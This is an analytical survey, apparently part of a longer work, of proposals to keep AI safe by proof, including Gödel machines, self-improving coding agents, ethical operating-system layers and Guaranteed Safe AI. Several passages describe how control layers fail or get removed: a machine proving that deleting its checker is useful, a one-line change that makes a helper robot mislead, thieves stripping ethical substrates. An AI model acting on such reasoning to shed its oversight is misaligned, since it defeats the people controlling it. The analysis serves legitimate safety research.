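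This is a good reply, and I expect most engineers would find it sufficient for a grid. But each generation has to keep T and its world model, or go back to people for approval. If a later version finds that the world model leaves out some way of harming people, it can't correct the model by itself. And if the machine understands the world much better than its overseers, they may not be able to judge the correction.

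Another option is to check each act without trusting the successor's reasoning in general. Grid 2 sends every proposed act to the original proof checker, with a proof that the act is safe. If the proof is valid, T proves that this act is safe, and nobody has to assume anything about proofs they haven't seen. But the old checker then has to stay in place forever, and Grid 2 has to justify every act in terms of the old world model, even if its own is much better.

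In the forum discussion *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one contributor suggests requiring a safety proof with every modification, and accepts that this would exclude some safe changes that have no proof. Another replies that this "obvious" strategy is where MIRI's work begins, and that the excluded changes are not the problem. The requirement works well when a modification affects a part whose behaviour engineers can describe completely, such as a sorting routine. But when a modification replaces the part that judges later modifications, its proof has to cover future judgements, and the Löbian obstacle returns.

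In the LessWrong discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one commenter doubts the need for this research, arguing that almost any learning is self-modification and that AI programs do it all the time. These programs do modify themselves, but without proofs, so they don't show how to preserve a guarantee through the change.

### Schmidhuber's machine that rewrites itself on proof

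*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, what people know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime.

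The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof that making the rewrite now has higher utility than leaving the program as it is. Leaving the program as it is includes continuing the search and perhaps finding something better later, so a successful proof shows that this rewrite has higher utility than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such changes globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

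The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. This doesn't worry Schmidhuber, who thinks humans could not do much in those cases either. But the Löbian obstacle makes the restriction tighter than it looks. The value of a rewrite depends partly on the later rewrites it leads to, and the new version will base those on proofs too. If both versions reason in the same formal system, the old one can't simply assume that the new one's proofs will be right.

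A more basic difficulty for an optimist is that the proof is about a rewrite's usefulness, as measured by the utility function. Suppose a checking layer delays every act by a tenth of a second, and the utility function rewards only a steady electricity supply. The machine could then have a valid proof that deleting the layer is useful. To prevent this, people would have to put everything they want to protect into the utility function, which is the optimist's first assumption again.

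### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try each change to an AI system and measure the result, instead of first proving whether it will help. They argue that such a proof is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. For example, a new tool for running tests might help one coding agent but confuse another, depending on how each agent's language model was trained.

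The program began with one coding agent, a language model with code that let it run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the program picked an agent from an archive, favouring those that had high scores and had produced few new agents. That agent read the logs of its own tests, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code, leaving the language model unchanged. The program then tested the new agent and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

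The researchers used two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Test | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used during the run | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench, with a newer language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |

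The last two rows are good evidence that the agents improved, because the gains carried over to a model and tasks that weren't used in the run. They also count against Schmidhuber's remark that people can't do much without a proof. But the drop from 38.0 to 30.7 suggests that an agent's score on the tasks used to select it can be too high. The original agent did about equally well on both sets of Polyglot tasks, so the 50 used for selection were probably no easier, and the winner probably owed some of its score on them to luck.

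Two ancestors of the program's best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, a bad change made later progress harder. Keeping worse versions is a sensible way to find better coding agents, but it is less attractive if a worse version might be a less safe one.

The researchers ran everything in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes, and found no harmful behaviour. They warn that if the tests don't measure safety, misalignment could grow from one generation to the next. Small risks also add up. If each new version had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dangerous but still passing its tests, the chance of at least one such version in 80 rounds would be about 8 per cent.

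Even for coding, the tests may measure the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent with a higher score is also better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, reports a mismatch between agents' scores and their ability to improve themselves. A safety test would face a harder version of this problem, because it would have to show what an agent's descendants will do from a sample of what the agent does now.

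The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure that maintains the archive and picks the parents, so people kept control of that part. Some other designs are less restricted. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, Live-SWE-Agent, that changes its own tools while working on a task, which leaves little time for anyone to approve the new version.

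### Kornai's attempt to make morality a theorem

Engineers have to repeat a proof or a test for each new version of a machine. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) looks for a limit that no rewrite could remove. No machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, however often it improves itself, because mathematicians have proved this impossible. Kornai wants to bind machines to a moral principle in the same way.

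The principle comes from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued in 1978 that anyone who acts on purpose must respect the freedom and well-being of others who do so. Kornai gives the main steps, leaving out several in between:

1. I do something voluntarily for a purpose.
2. The purpose is good, by my own definition of "good".
3. I can't act at all without freedom and well-being.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods.
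5. I have a right to them.
6. Other agents who act on purpose have a right to theirs.
7. So every such agent has this right.

If the argument works, it applies to any machine that is rational and acts on purpose, whoever built it. It would therefore help with the optimist's fifth assumption as well as the fourth, because it would also cover a rival firm's machine. None of the other methods so far helps with the fifth.

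Kornai claims the result only "provided Gewirth's argument can be formally shown to be conclusive", and that condition is hard to meet. Gewirth's full argument takes 380 pages and a skeleton version 60. Formalising it would require a logic that handles actions, intentions that last over time, rights and necessity. Because the stakes are so high, Kornai wants to rely only on short arguments, such as a basic theorem about finite groups whose computer-checked proof has 350 lines. He takes mass extinctions, about one every 10^8 years, as a natural background risk, and 10^56 operations a year as the physical limit for a processor. He therefore asks for no more than one error in 10^64 operations. With the computers of his time, at about 10^17 operations a year, the same reasoning would give one in 10^25, which is still far beyond what anyone could confirm by testing.

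The argument may also be wrong. Kornai quotes the philosopher Kai Nielsen, who thinks it "just has to be wrong" somewhere, and line 5 is an obvious place to look for the error. A machine needs electricity, so it may count electricity as a necessary good, but it can secure a supply without claiming that anybody ought to provide one. Gewirth would reply that it must at least hold that others ought not to cut it off. But the machine could resist being cut off without taking a view on whether cutting it off would be wrong. A formal proof needs a premise that excludes this machine, and the optimist then has to show that every powerful machine satisfies that premise.

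No one can square the circle, whatever they want, but an agent can accept a conclusive proof that it ought to respect people's rights and still violate them. Kornai admits that the pain of contradicting oneself is "relatively mild". He hopes for a further theorem, that no system of logic can prove more than another unless it also proves Gewirth's conclusion. Machines with the better logic would then accept that conclusion and could restrain the others. He calls this idea speculative, and he still assumes that a machine that can prove the conclusion will follow it.

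The machine would also have to recognise humans as agents who act on purpose. People seldom see fish that way, and Kornai asks what would stop a machine from denying humans the same recognition. He considers a cautious rule of treating anything that looks and acts like such an agent as one, but he doesn't know how to prove that a rational machine must adopt it. Without such a proof, designers would have to build the rule in, and a machine that rewrites itself could remove it.

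## Ethical robots altered by their makers or by thieves

People can also remove a machine's rules, and it may not take them long. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) describe building a robot that helped a player win a guessing game, then making it cheat by changing one line of its program. It chose its actions in much the same way as the Bristol rescue robot, which Winfield had also worked on.

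### A helper, a competitor and an aggressor

The game imitates a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and you bet on which one. Vanderelst and Winfield used two Nao robots, humanoids 60 centimetres tall. One played the human and the other the helper. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one wrong, and a robot pressed a button by walking onto it. Only the helper knew which button was correct when the "human" set off towards one of them.

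The helper had five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left button or point to the right button. About once a second, its program worked out which button the human was approaching and predicted where both robots would end up after each action. It assumed that the human would go wherever the helper pointed. It then scored each robot's predicted position:

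score = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the robot's final distance from the wrong button. A robot on the wrong button scores 0.08, and a robot a metre or more away scores almost exactly 1. The next line of the program turns the two scores into a single value, q, for the action:

- In the helper, q is the human's score.
- In the competitor, q is the robot's own score.
- In the aggressor, q is minus the human's score.

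The robot takes the action with the highest q if the highest and lowest q values differ by more than 0.2. The table shows how this works when the robot stays where it is and the buttons are at least a metre apart.

| Human is heading for | Robot's action | q in the helper | q in the aggressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong button | Do nothing | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| The wrong button | Point to the correct one | 1.00 | −1.00 |
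| The correct button | Do nothing | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| The correct button | Point to the wrong one | 0.08 | −0.08 |

The robots behaved as expected from these values. Vanderelst and Winfield show three runs for each combination of program version and human starting choice. The helper pointed out the correct button when the human was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise left the human alone. The competitor went to the correct button itself, whatever the human was doing. The aggressor pointed to the wrong button when the human was heading for the correct one, and otherwise did nothing.

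Three runs are enough to show that the change works. They can't show how long a real person would trust a robot that lies, because the robot playing the human always followed advice. The researchers also had the program's source code, and a thief without it would have to work harder to find the line to change.

Still, the experiment exposes a problem for the optimist. A robot that helps people has to predict what they will do and know what is good for them, and a robot that cheats them needs the same knowledge. A robot with a better world model can therefore do more harm after someone reverses its aims.

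Proofs about how a robot chooses, like those for the rescue robot, do not solve this problem, because a similar theorem would hold for the aggressor, which reliably takes the action with the highest q. Engineers could also prove that q is the human's score, and that proof would fail for the altered program. But someone would have to repeat the check after the alteration, and a thief has no reason to do so.

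### Why Winfield turned to the law

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent the misuse of ethical robots and that governments need to regulate them. They consider making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails, but doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker.

In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield describes a variant in which a robot that fails the check keeps running without its ethical rules. By blocking the connection to the server, an attacker could stop every robot in a hospital under the first version, or disable their ethical rules under the second.

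Winfield distinguishes three risks. The first is that a manufacturer might build in unethical behaviour for profit, which he compares to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015. He thinks the fear of exposure is a strong deterrent, but sees no technical remedy. The second is that users or technicians might choose bad settings, which designers can prevent by not offering any settings. The third and most serious is that hackers might change the ethical rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turn the cars into weapons.

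Hackers can also attack ordinary cars, but Winfield thinks those are much harder to turn into weapons. An ethical robot's behaviour depends on a small number of rules, so an attacker knows what to change. In 2016 he believed the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but in 2018 he seriously doubted whether anyone should put ethical decision-making into driverless cars, even under strong regulation.

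### An ethical layer in the operating system

Bringsjord's group had already proposed a technical remedy, which was to build ethical controls into a robot's operating system. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) imagine that NATO has given all its military robots excellent ethical controls, but as programs that run on top of the operating system. Terrorists steal a robot, delete those programs and use everything else. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare such controls to the speed limiters in many cars. Owners can disable a limiter with instructions from the internet and still drive the car.

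They therefore want every robot's operating system to contain an "ethical substrate", a checking layer between all the robot's higher-level programs and its sensors and motors. Every action those programs plan would need the layer's approval, and ideally so would every change to the software, including each new module. The idea draws partly on the verification of operating system kernels such as seL4.

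The layer should also catch modules that are harmless individually but dangerous together. In a story by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord set in 2084, a healthcare company buys an empathy module called COLT for its nursing robots. One robot looks after a dying man whose six-year-old daughter will probably end up on the streets. The robot comes across a television drama about a chemistry teacher with cancer who makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family, and COLT decides that the robot should do the same.

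They then work through a simpler case in logic. The robot has COLT and an information-gathering module called GEN. With one correction, explained below, its premises are:

| Source | Premises |
|---|---|
| COLT | The robot takes care of the patient's needs. |
| GEN | The patient needs money. No other legal activity is open to the robot. |
| Background facts | If the robot takes care of his needs and he needs money, it gives him money. If it gives him money, it has money. If it has money, it sells drugs or does some other, legal activity. If it sells drugs, it commits an illegal act. |
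| The designers' ban | The robot commits no illegal act. |

Suppose engineers check each module separately against the background facts and the ban. COLT passes, because nothing in its premise implies that the patient needs money. GEN passes too, because nothing in its premises makes the robot help him. The conflict appears only when both modules are present:

1. The robot takes care of the patient's needs, and he needs money, so it gives him money.
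2. It therefore has money.
3. So it sells drugs or does some other, legal activity.
4. No other legal activity is open to it, so it sells drugs.
5. It therefore commits an illegal act, which contradicts the ban.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave the combined premises to a theorem prover called SNARK, which found the contradiction. This check has to happen before the robot starts using COLT because, as in the case of the surgeon who skipped an operation, a prover could derive permission for anything from contradictory premises.

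The printed formulas need some repair. Taking care of the patient also appears among the background facts, so GEN would conflict with the ban even without COLT. The table leaves that duplicate out. The ban is printed as *illegal-act*, which, in a prover, would mean that the robot does break the law, but the contradiction requires ¬*illegal-act*.

Their example also assumes that the robot obeys, as the 2006 hospital proof did. COLT makes caring for the patient obligatory, but the derivation works only if the robot actually does so. In their logic, a duty to do one thing implies a duty to do another only when logic alone proves that doing the first implies doing the second. The patient's need for money is a fact about him that logic alone cannot prove, so the duty to care for him does not imply a duty to pay him.

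### What the check could miss

The check can find only conflicts that follow from the premises. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention that COLT might invent an equally addictive drug that no law covers yet. Selling it would not be illegal, so the check would find no contradiction and COLT would pass. A missing fact might also make the layer reject COLT unnecessarily, for example if GEN lacked the information that a charity would support the daughter.

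When the layer finds a conflict, it can reject the new module or look for the smallest set of changes that makes the premises consistent. In the nursing example, deleting either COLT's duty or the ban on illegal acts would restore consistency with one change. The number of changes therefore gives no reason to delete the duty rather than the ban, so somebody has to mark the rules that a repair may never alter.

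A slow theorem prover would also be more dangerous here than in the 2006 design. The hospital robots act only when the prover finds a proof, so they wait if it takes too long. But if the layer accepts a module whenever the prover finds no contradiction, it will also accept a module when the prover runs out of time. A program can always determine whether the premises are consistent in the simple logic of the example, but not in the much richer logics that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want to use. Engineers could instead require positive evidence of consistency, such as a description of a situation in which all the premises are true, and reject any module without it.

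The layer might not stop the cheating Nao robot either. If it forbids misleading the user and has accurate information about which button is correct, it will veto pointing to the wrong one. But if that information comes from the program the thief altered, the thief can leave the ban alone and make the program report the wrong button as correct. The layer therefore needs its own reliable source of facts, which is part of the optimist's third assumption.

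In 2015 Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had no access to the operating systems of any healthcare or military robots. They also wanted the layer verified, and had some hope that untrained players could do part of that work through games without realising it. In their 2021 paper on machines that receive conflicting reports, Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that only an ethical substrate offers "any guarantee" that the chosen ethical code will remain in force. They said that they had not completed this step in their own case study, but that doing so would need no new research.

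### People who build or replace the whole system

An ethical substrate can protect a robot only while it remains installed. The terrorists who steal the NATO robot could erase its operating system and install another. This takes more skill than deleting a few programs, but the thieves would still have the robot's motors, cameras and gun.

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, answer that engineers can put the ethical controls at "an immutable hardware level". They propose guns that lock when an AI system proves that firing would be wrong. In simulation, their theorem prover took less than a second to prove that an attacker's gun must lock, and three seconds to prove that a police officer's gun must not lock.

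If the ethical layer is built into the hardware, thieves would have to replace electronics as well as programs, and hardware that runs only approved programs could make this harder still. But a layer that nobody can alter can't be corrected, so a hospital that had installed code J would have to scrap its robots or replace their electronics. If the manufacturer keeps a key for making corrections, it or anyone who steals the key can make the kind of change that turned the Nao helper into an aggressor.

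A manufacturer can also leave the layer out from the start. Bringsjord and colleagues consider this objection using the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris. The killers' rifles had been bought legally in Slovakia and would not have contained any ethical AI. The researchers reply that the protective AI need not be in the weapon. In a city full of sensors, AI systems could notice armed men on their way to an attack and stop them.

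This is a reasonable answer, but it replaces a guarantee about each machine with surveillance by other machines. The researchers require those systems to be able to learn people's intentions, which is much harder than locking a gun. A network that can stop anyone from crossing Paris also already has much of the power needed for a takeover.

### The odds that one machine has no layer

Suppose there are 10,000 powerful machines, and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of lacking the ethical layer. The chance that all of them have it is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045 per cent. So at least one almost certainly lacks it, and on average ten do. To bring the chance that any machine lacks it below 1 per cent, each machine's chance would have to fall to about one in a million.

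The failures may not be independent, because the hackers Winfield describes could alter a whole fleet at once. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that all 10,000 machines lose the layer together, and otherwise they all keep it. The average number of machines without the layer is still ten, but the chance that at least one lacks it falls to 0.1 per cent. A failure would be more serious, though, because 10,000 unguarded machines could do things together that ten scattered ones could not.

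Yampolskiy raises this kind of worry on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). He says that controlling superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, even against malevolent people or hackers. He therefore wants a permanent ban on building general superintelligence. He is right that the optimist's fifth assumption allows no exceptions.

But one unguarded machine could do harm without being able to take over. An altered nursing robot could steal from its patient, but to gain lasting control over humanity it would need money, electricity and access to other systems. It would also have to get past many people and thousands of guarded machines, some of which would probably detect it. Most of the 10,000 machines might be incapable of a takeover even without the layer. If only ten were capable, the chance that at least one of those ten lacks the layer would be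 about 1 per cent.

Some machines could do better than the nursing robot. An unguarded program might soon copy itself onto thousands of other computers. It could also act immediately, while guarded machines waited for proofs. Whether a single machine is enough depends mainly on how far its abilities exceed those of the people and machines that oppose it, which the coverage calculation does not measure.

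### Bringsjord's later position

In 2008 Bringsjord feared only what people might do with robots. In an interview with CIO around 2014, *AI researcher says amoral robots pose a danger to humanity*, he said he was worried about people making machines do evil things and also about "the machines doing evil things on their own". He added that "we would cease to exist" if we totally ignored the problem.

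Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a set of lecture slides, put the danger into a formula: "Powerful(x) + Autonomous(x) + Intelligent(x) = Dangerous(x)/Destroy_Us". The plus and equals signs are informal. Nallur, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, a paper of which Bringsjord is a co-author, give the idea in words, which we can write as:

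∀x ((Powerful(x) ∧ Autonomous(x) ∧ Intelligent(x)) → Dangerous(x))

Any artificial agent that is powerful, autonomous and intelligent is dangerous. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also accept a stronger version, in which such an agent is able to destroy all of humanity. They do not assume that AI will ever reach superhuman levels.

The formula also applies to machines with an ethical substrate. If "dangerous" means likely to do harm, either the formula is false for such machines or the substrate does not make them safe. If it means able to do harm, as a loaded gun is even in the hands of someone who will never fire it, Bringsjord can keep both the formula and his remedy. This second reading is probably better, because the stronger version of the formula is about a capability. But it also means that a thief who removes the substrate gets a machine able to destroy humanity, which makes gaps in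 coverage much more serious.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu still say they have no serious misgivings about their method, which they now divide into four steps. People choose an ethical theory and code, automate the reasoning, build it into the operating system and put the result into a machine. The two researchers claim that formal guarantees are then "readily available". But they also agree with their two co-authors that testing and monitoring after release are currently essential, whereas Bringsjord was more critical of testing in 2006.

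They are also concerned that machines built this way might be "pulverized (or at least brushed aside)" by more powerful or more intelligent unethical machines, a problem they leave for later work. They suggest building ethical machines with superior power and intelligence to serve as "guardians" of humanity.

This is a large concession for an optimist, because a disaster could still happen even if every machine with the layer behaved well. The guardians would have to be stronger than any machine without the layer, and stay stronger as other people built new ones. By Bringsjord's own formula they would also be dangerous, so an error in their ethical code, or a change made by a thief, could do more harm than in any other machine. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu have not settled which code to give them. They find that the main ethical theories contradict one another and hope to base the guardians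 on a minimal selection, but they admit that their solution is not yet developed enough to recommend.

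## Proposals to confine advanced AI by proof: provably safe systems and Guaranteed Safe AI

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's guardians would have to be more powerful than the machines they hold back. A proof checker can be much weaker than the machine whose proofs it checks, because confirming a proof is far easier than finding one. It takes some work to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can check in a minute that 83 × 97 is an answer, even if it came from someone they don't trust. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base a plan for controlling AGI on this difference in difficulty.

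### An untrusted author and a trusted checker

The plan divides the making of a program into four jobs:

1. An AI system works out how to do a task, usually by training a neural network.
2. People write the specification, and AI helps them notice what they have left out.
3. An AI system writes an ordinary program for the task.
4. An AI system proves that the program meets the specification.

The program comes with its proof, as George Necula proposed in 1998 under the name "proof-carrying code". Before a computer runs the program, a checker goes through the proof line by line and rejects it if any line breaks a rule. AI may write the program and the proof, but not the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that is only 300 lines of Python. Nobody has to understand the proof, which might be millions of lines long, or trust the AI system that wrote it.

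In the 2006 hospital design, the engineers had to trust the robot's theorem prover. These proposals strengthen the optimist's case by allowing for a hostile prover.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs people end up using will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of networks look too messy for such proofs. A network would do the learning, and AI would then translate what it had learned into ordinary code. They argue that networks succeed because of how well they learn, not how they run after training, so the translation need not make the program worse. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small success in which an automated method examined a trained network and produced Python code for the addition algorithm the network had learned. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly,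 including numbers that never appeared in training.

Addition follows a short rule, but nobody knows one for telling whether a remark is sarcastic. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro raise the related concern that an AI system able to put all its own knowledge into code might already have to be an AGI, in which case the safeguard could come too late. They therefore also suggest that a second AI system study the first one's network from outside.

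### Computers that refuse unproved programs

A proof checker is useless if people can run programs without it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want hardware that runs only programs with a valid proof, so that breaking the rules would be physically impossible rather than just illegal. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Because nobody could supply the required proofs of safety, the chips would not run the design program, the DNA synthesis machine would not process the order, and the drones would not fly.

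They also list simpler devices. A program could have an expiry date, or a chip could work only in permitted places. A chip could also need a steady supply of digital tokens, which a regulator could withhold to stop it. It could erase its secret keys if somebody tampered with it. The proofs for these devices concern clocks, location sensors and locks, which engineers can specify exactly. Withholding tokens would stop an AI system whatever it was trying to do, so this control needs no proof about the system's behaviour. Like the ethical substrate, however, these devices protect people only from machines that have them, and a great many existing chips do not.

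The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument for "only" starts from Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorems), which states that whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if no proof of safety exists, safety fails in at least one model. Tegmark and Omohundro infer that there must be a way to violate safety, and that a powerful enough AGI may well find it.

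The inference from the lack of a proof to a flaw in the machine works if the axioms describe the machine and its surroundings completely. If they don't, the model in which safety fails may be a situation that can never arise. For example, "Mary loves Tom" doesn't prove that Tom loves Mary, but he may. People may also fail to find a proof that exists. So the lack of a proof doesn't show that a machine has a flaw. Their more practical point, that a clever adversary can fake evidence of safety much more easily than a proof, is better.

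### World model, specification and verifier

"Safe for people" is not a property of a program alone, since it depends on what the program's outputs do in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make this dependence explicit. Their 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe AI system, as they define it, has three parts besides the AI itself:

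- a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee can be a proof that harm never happens in the model, a proved upper limit on its probability, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable with more computation. The definition also requires the world model to cover every possible future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. Ideally, public deliberation should set the acceptable level of risk.

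Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales have different lengths, so a 4 on one does not correspond to a 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No numerical guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can look inside | Human judges follow their intuitions | Improvised tests |
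| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few manageable properties | Tests that fill in a template at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics | Logical formulas in which neural networks link some concepts to the world | An automatic search for inputs that cause failures |
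| 5 | None, because the property holds in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 together |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
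| 9 | – | – | A proved limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 as good enough for a strong guarantee. The top level for world models suits properties that do not depend on the world, such as "this program never prints more than ten characters". A world model at level 4 would need more than physics. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells, which people have to learn from observation.

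People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour, and they point out that such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest that the world model instead list a range of things a person might do, without predicting which, and that the proof cover all of them.

### One request to a power grid

ARIA has funded work on a task that suits this approach, which is coordinating the devices on Britain's power grid. According to the Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the power system has to take in millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries over the next decade. That is too many for one central program to direct. AI agents that learn to coordinate the devices come without safety guarantees, so grid operators don't use these agents. The University of Oxford (2025) says the project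 aims to give operators the confidence to use them. The potential savings are large, since ARIA (2024) puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid in 2022/3 at £7 billion.

This example is much simpler than the real project, and its numbers are invented. A town's transformer can carry 10 megawatts (MW). When people get home, they plug in 2,000 electric cars that each draw 7 kilowatts, so charging them all at once would take 14 MW. At five o'clock the operator asks an AI system how many cars should charge during the next half hour.

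1. The AI system proposes 300 cars and supplies a proof that this is safe.
2. In the world model, the town's homes use between 6 and 7.5 MW, and up to 50 owners override the schedule and charge anyway. The probability that the town goes outside these ranges is at most one in a million.
3. The specification requires the load to stay at or below 10 MW and every home to keep its supply.
4. The checker confirms the worst case within the ranges: 7.5 + (300 × 0.007) + (50 × 0.007) = 9.95 MW. The probability of an overload is therefore at most one in a million, if the model is right.
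5. The control hardware gives 300 cars permission to charge, and the permissions expire at half past five.
6. A monitor compares the homes' actual demand with the model. If it reaches 7.8 MW, the model is wrong, and a simple backup controller takes over and lets only 100 cars charge.

If the AI system had proposed 350 cars, the worst case would have been 10.3 MW and the checker would have rejected the plan, however persuasive the AI's reasons sounded. The last two steps follow advice from Dalrymple and colleagues. A short approval period leaves less to verify, and a backup is necessary wherever a machine can't safely stop, as with a moving car.

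Suppose the charging company updates its phone app so that owners can override the schedule with one tap. On a cold evening, when homes are using 7.5 MW, 120 owners do so, and the load rises to 10.44 MW. The proof was valid and the AI system did nothing wrong, but the figure of 50 was out of date. The monitor does not detect the problem because it measures only the homes.

This AI system could hardly take over anything, mainly because its only output is a number of cars. For an assistant that writes emails, the world model has to include the range of things people might do after reading them. If that range includes handing over a password, the proof will fail for a great many harmless emails, and the checker will reject them. If the range leaves that out, one persuasive email could break the guarantee. A cautious range of behaviour works well for car owners because they can do only limited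 harm to the transformer.

### How much of the risk a proof removes

A proof limits the chance of harm only if its assumptions are true. Let *b* be the proved limit on the chance of harm when every assumption holds, and let *a* be the chance that at least one assumption is false. Harm can happen while all the assumptions hold, with a probability of at most *b*, or while one of them is false, with a probability of at most *a*. So:

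P(harm) ≤ *b* + *a*

Suppose the proved limit, *b*, is one in a million and the chance of a false assumption is one in a hundred. The total is then at most 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001. Reducing *b* to zero would lower this only to 0.01, while halving the chance of a false assumption would lower it to 0.005001. With numbers like these, nearly all the remaining effort should go into the assumptions.

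Dalrymple and colleagues give a version for a machine that acts many times. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets the specification in the model for *n* steps, the policy will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in a million and the machine makes a decision every half hour, a year has 17,520 steps and the guaranteed probability is at least about 98.3 per cent. As with the hospital robots, the guarantee weakens as machines are added, so a country with thousands of transformers would need a far smaller ε.

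A monitor can reduce *a*. If it caught nine out of ten false assumptions in time, whatever their cause, the second term would fall from 0.01 to 0.001. But a monitor and a world model often miss the same things, as in the phone app example, because the same engineers decided what to measure.

Engineers can estimate *a* for transformers from decades of records. No such records exist for takeovers, so nobody knows how often a model of human society would leave out a way for a machine to gain control, though it may be more than one time in a hundred.

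### Whether the difficulty only moves

Hatfield-Dodds thinks a world model only moves the problem. He would rather people did threat modelling directly, by asking what could go wrong and why they expect that it would or wouldn't. For the DNA synthesis machine, he says in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, proving that a new molecule is safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists do not yet know what all the DNA in humans is, and the proof would also need quantum chemistry.

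Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more modest machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Given a list of forbidden sequences, engineers can specify exactly what the machine must not make, and checking this requires no microbiology. Limiting the guarantee to listed sequences makes the proof possible, but the machine would still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed.

They give three replies to doubts about world models in general. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model produces a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Second, an AI system could take control only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate enough world models are possible. Third, every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and using a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

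The third reply seems right to me, and it answers part of Hatfield-Dodds's complaint, because people can criticise a model more precisely when it is written down. The second is weaker, because a machine needs to find only one plan that works, while the world model has to cover every plan that might work. The machine could also contain an accurate model in a form that nobody can read. My objection to the first is that a model can include only the uncertainty its makers know about. Nobody would have widened the range of 50 overrides to allow for an app update they hadn't heard of.

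Andrew Dickson makes a more detailed case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He writes that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very difficult to get. He adds that engineers have understood such limits for decades, and he is puzzled that leading advocates of verification have mostly dismissed them.

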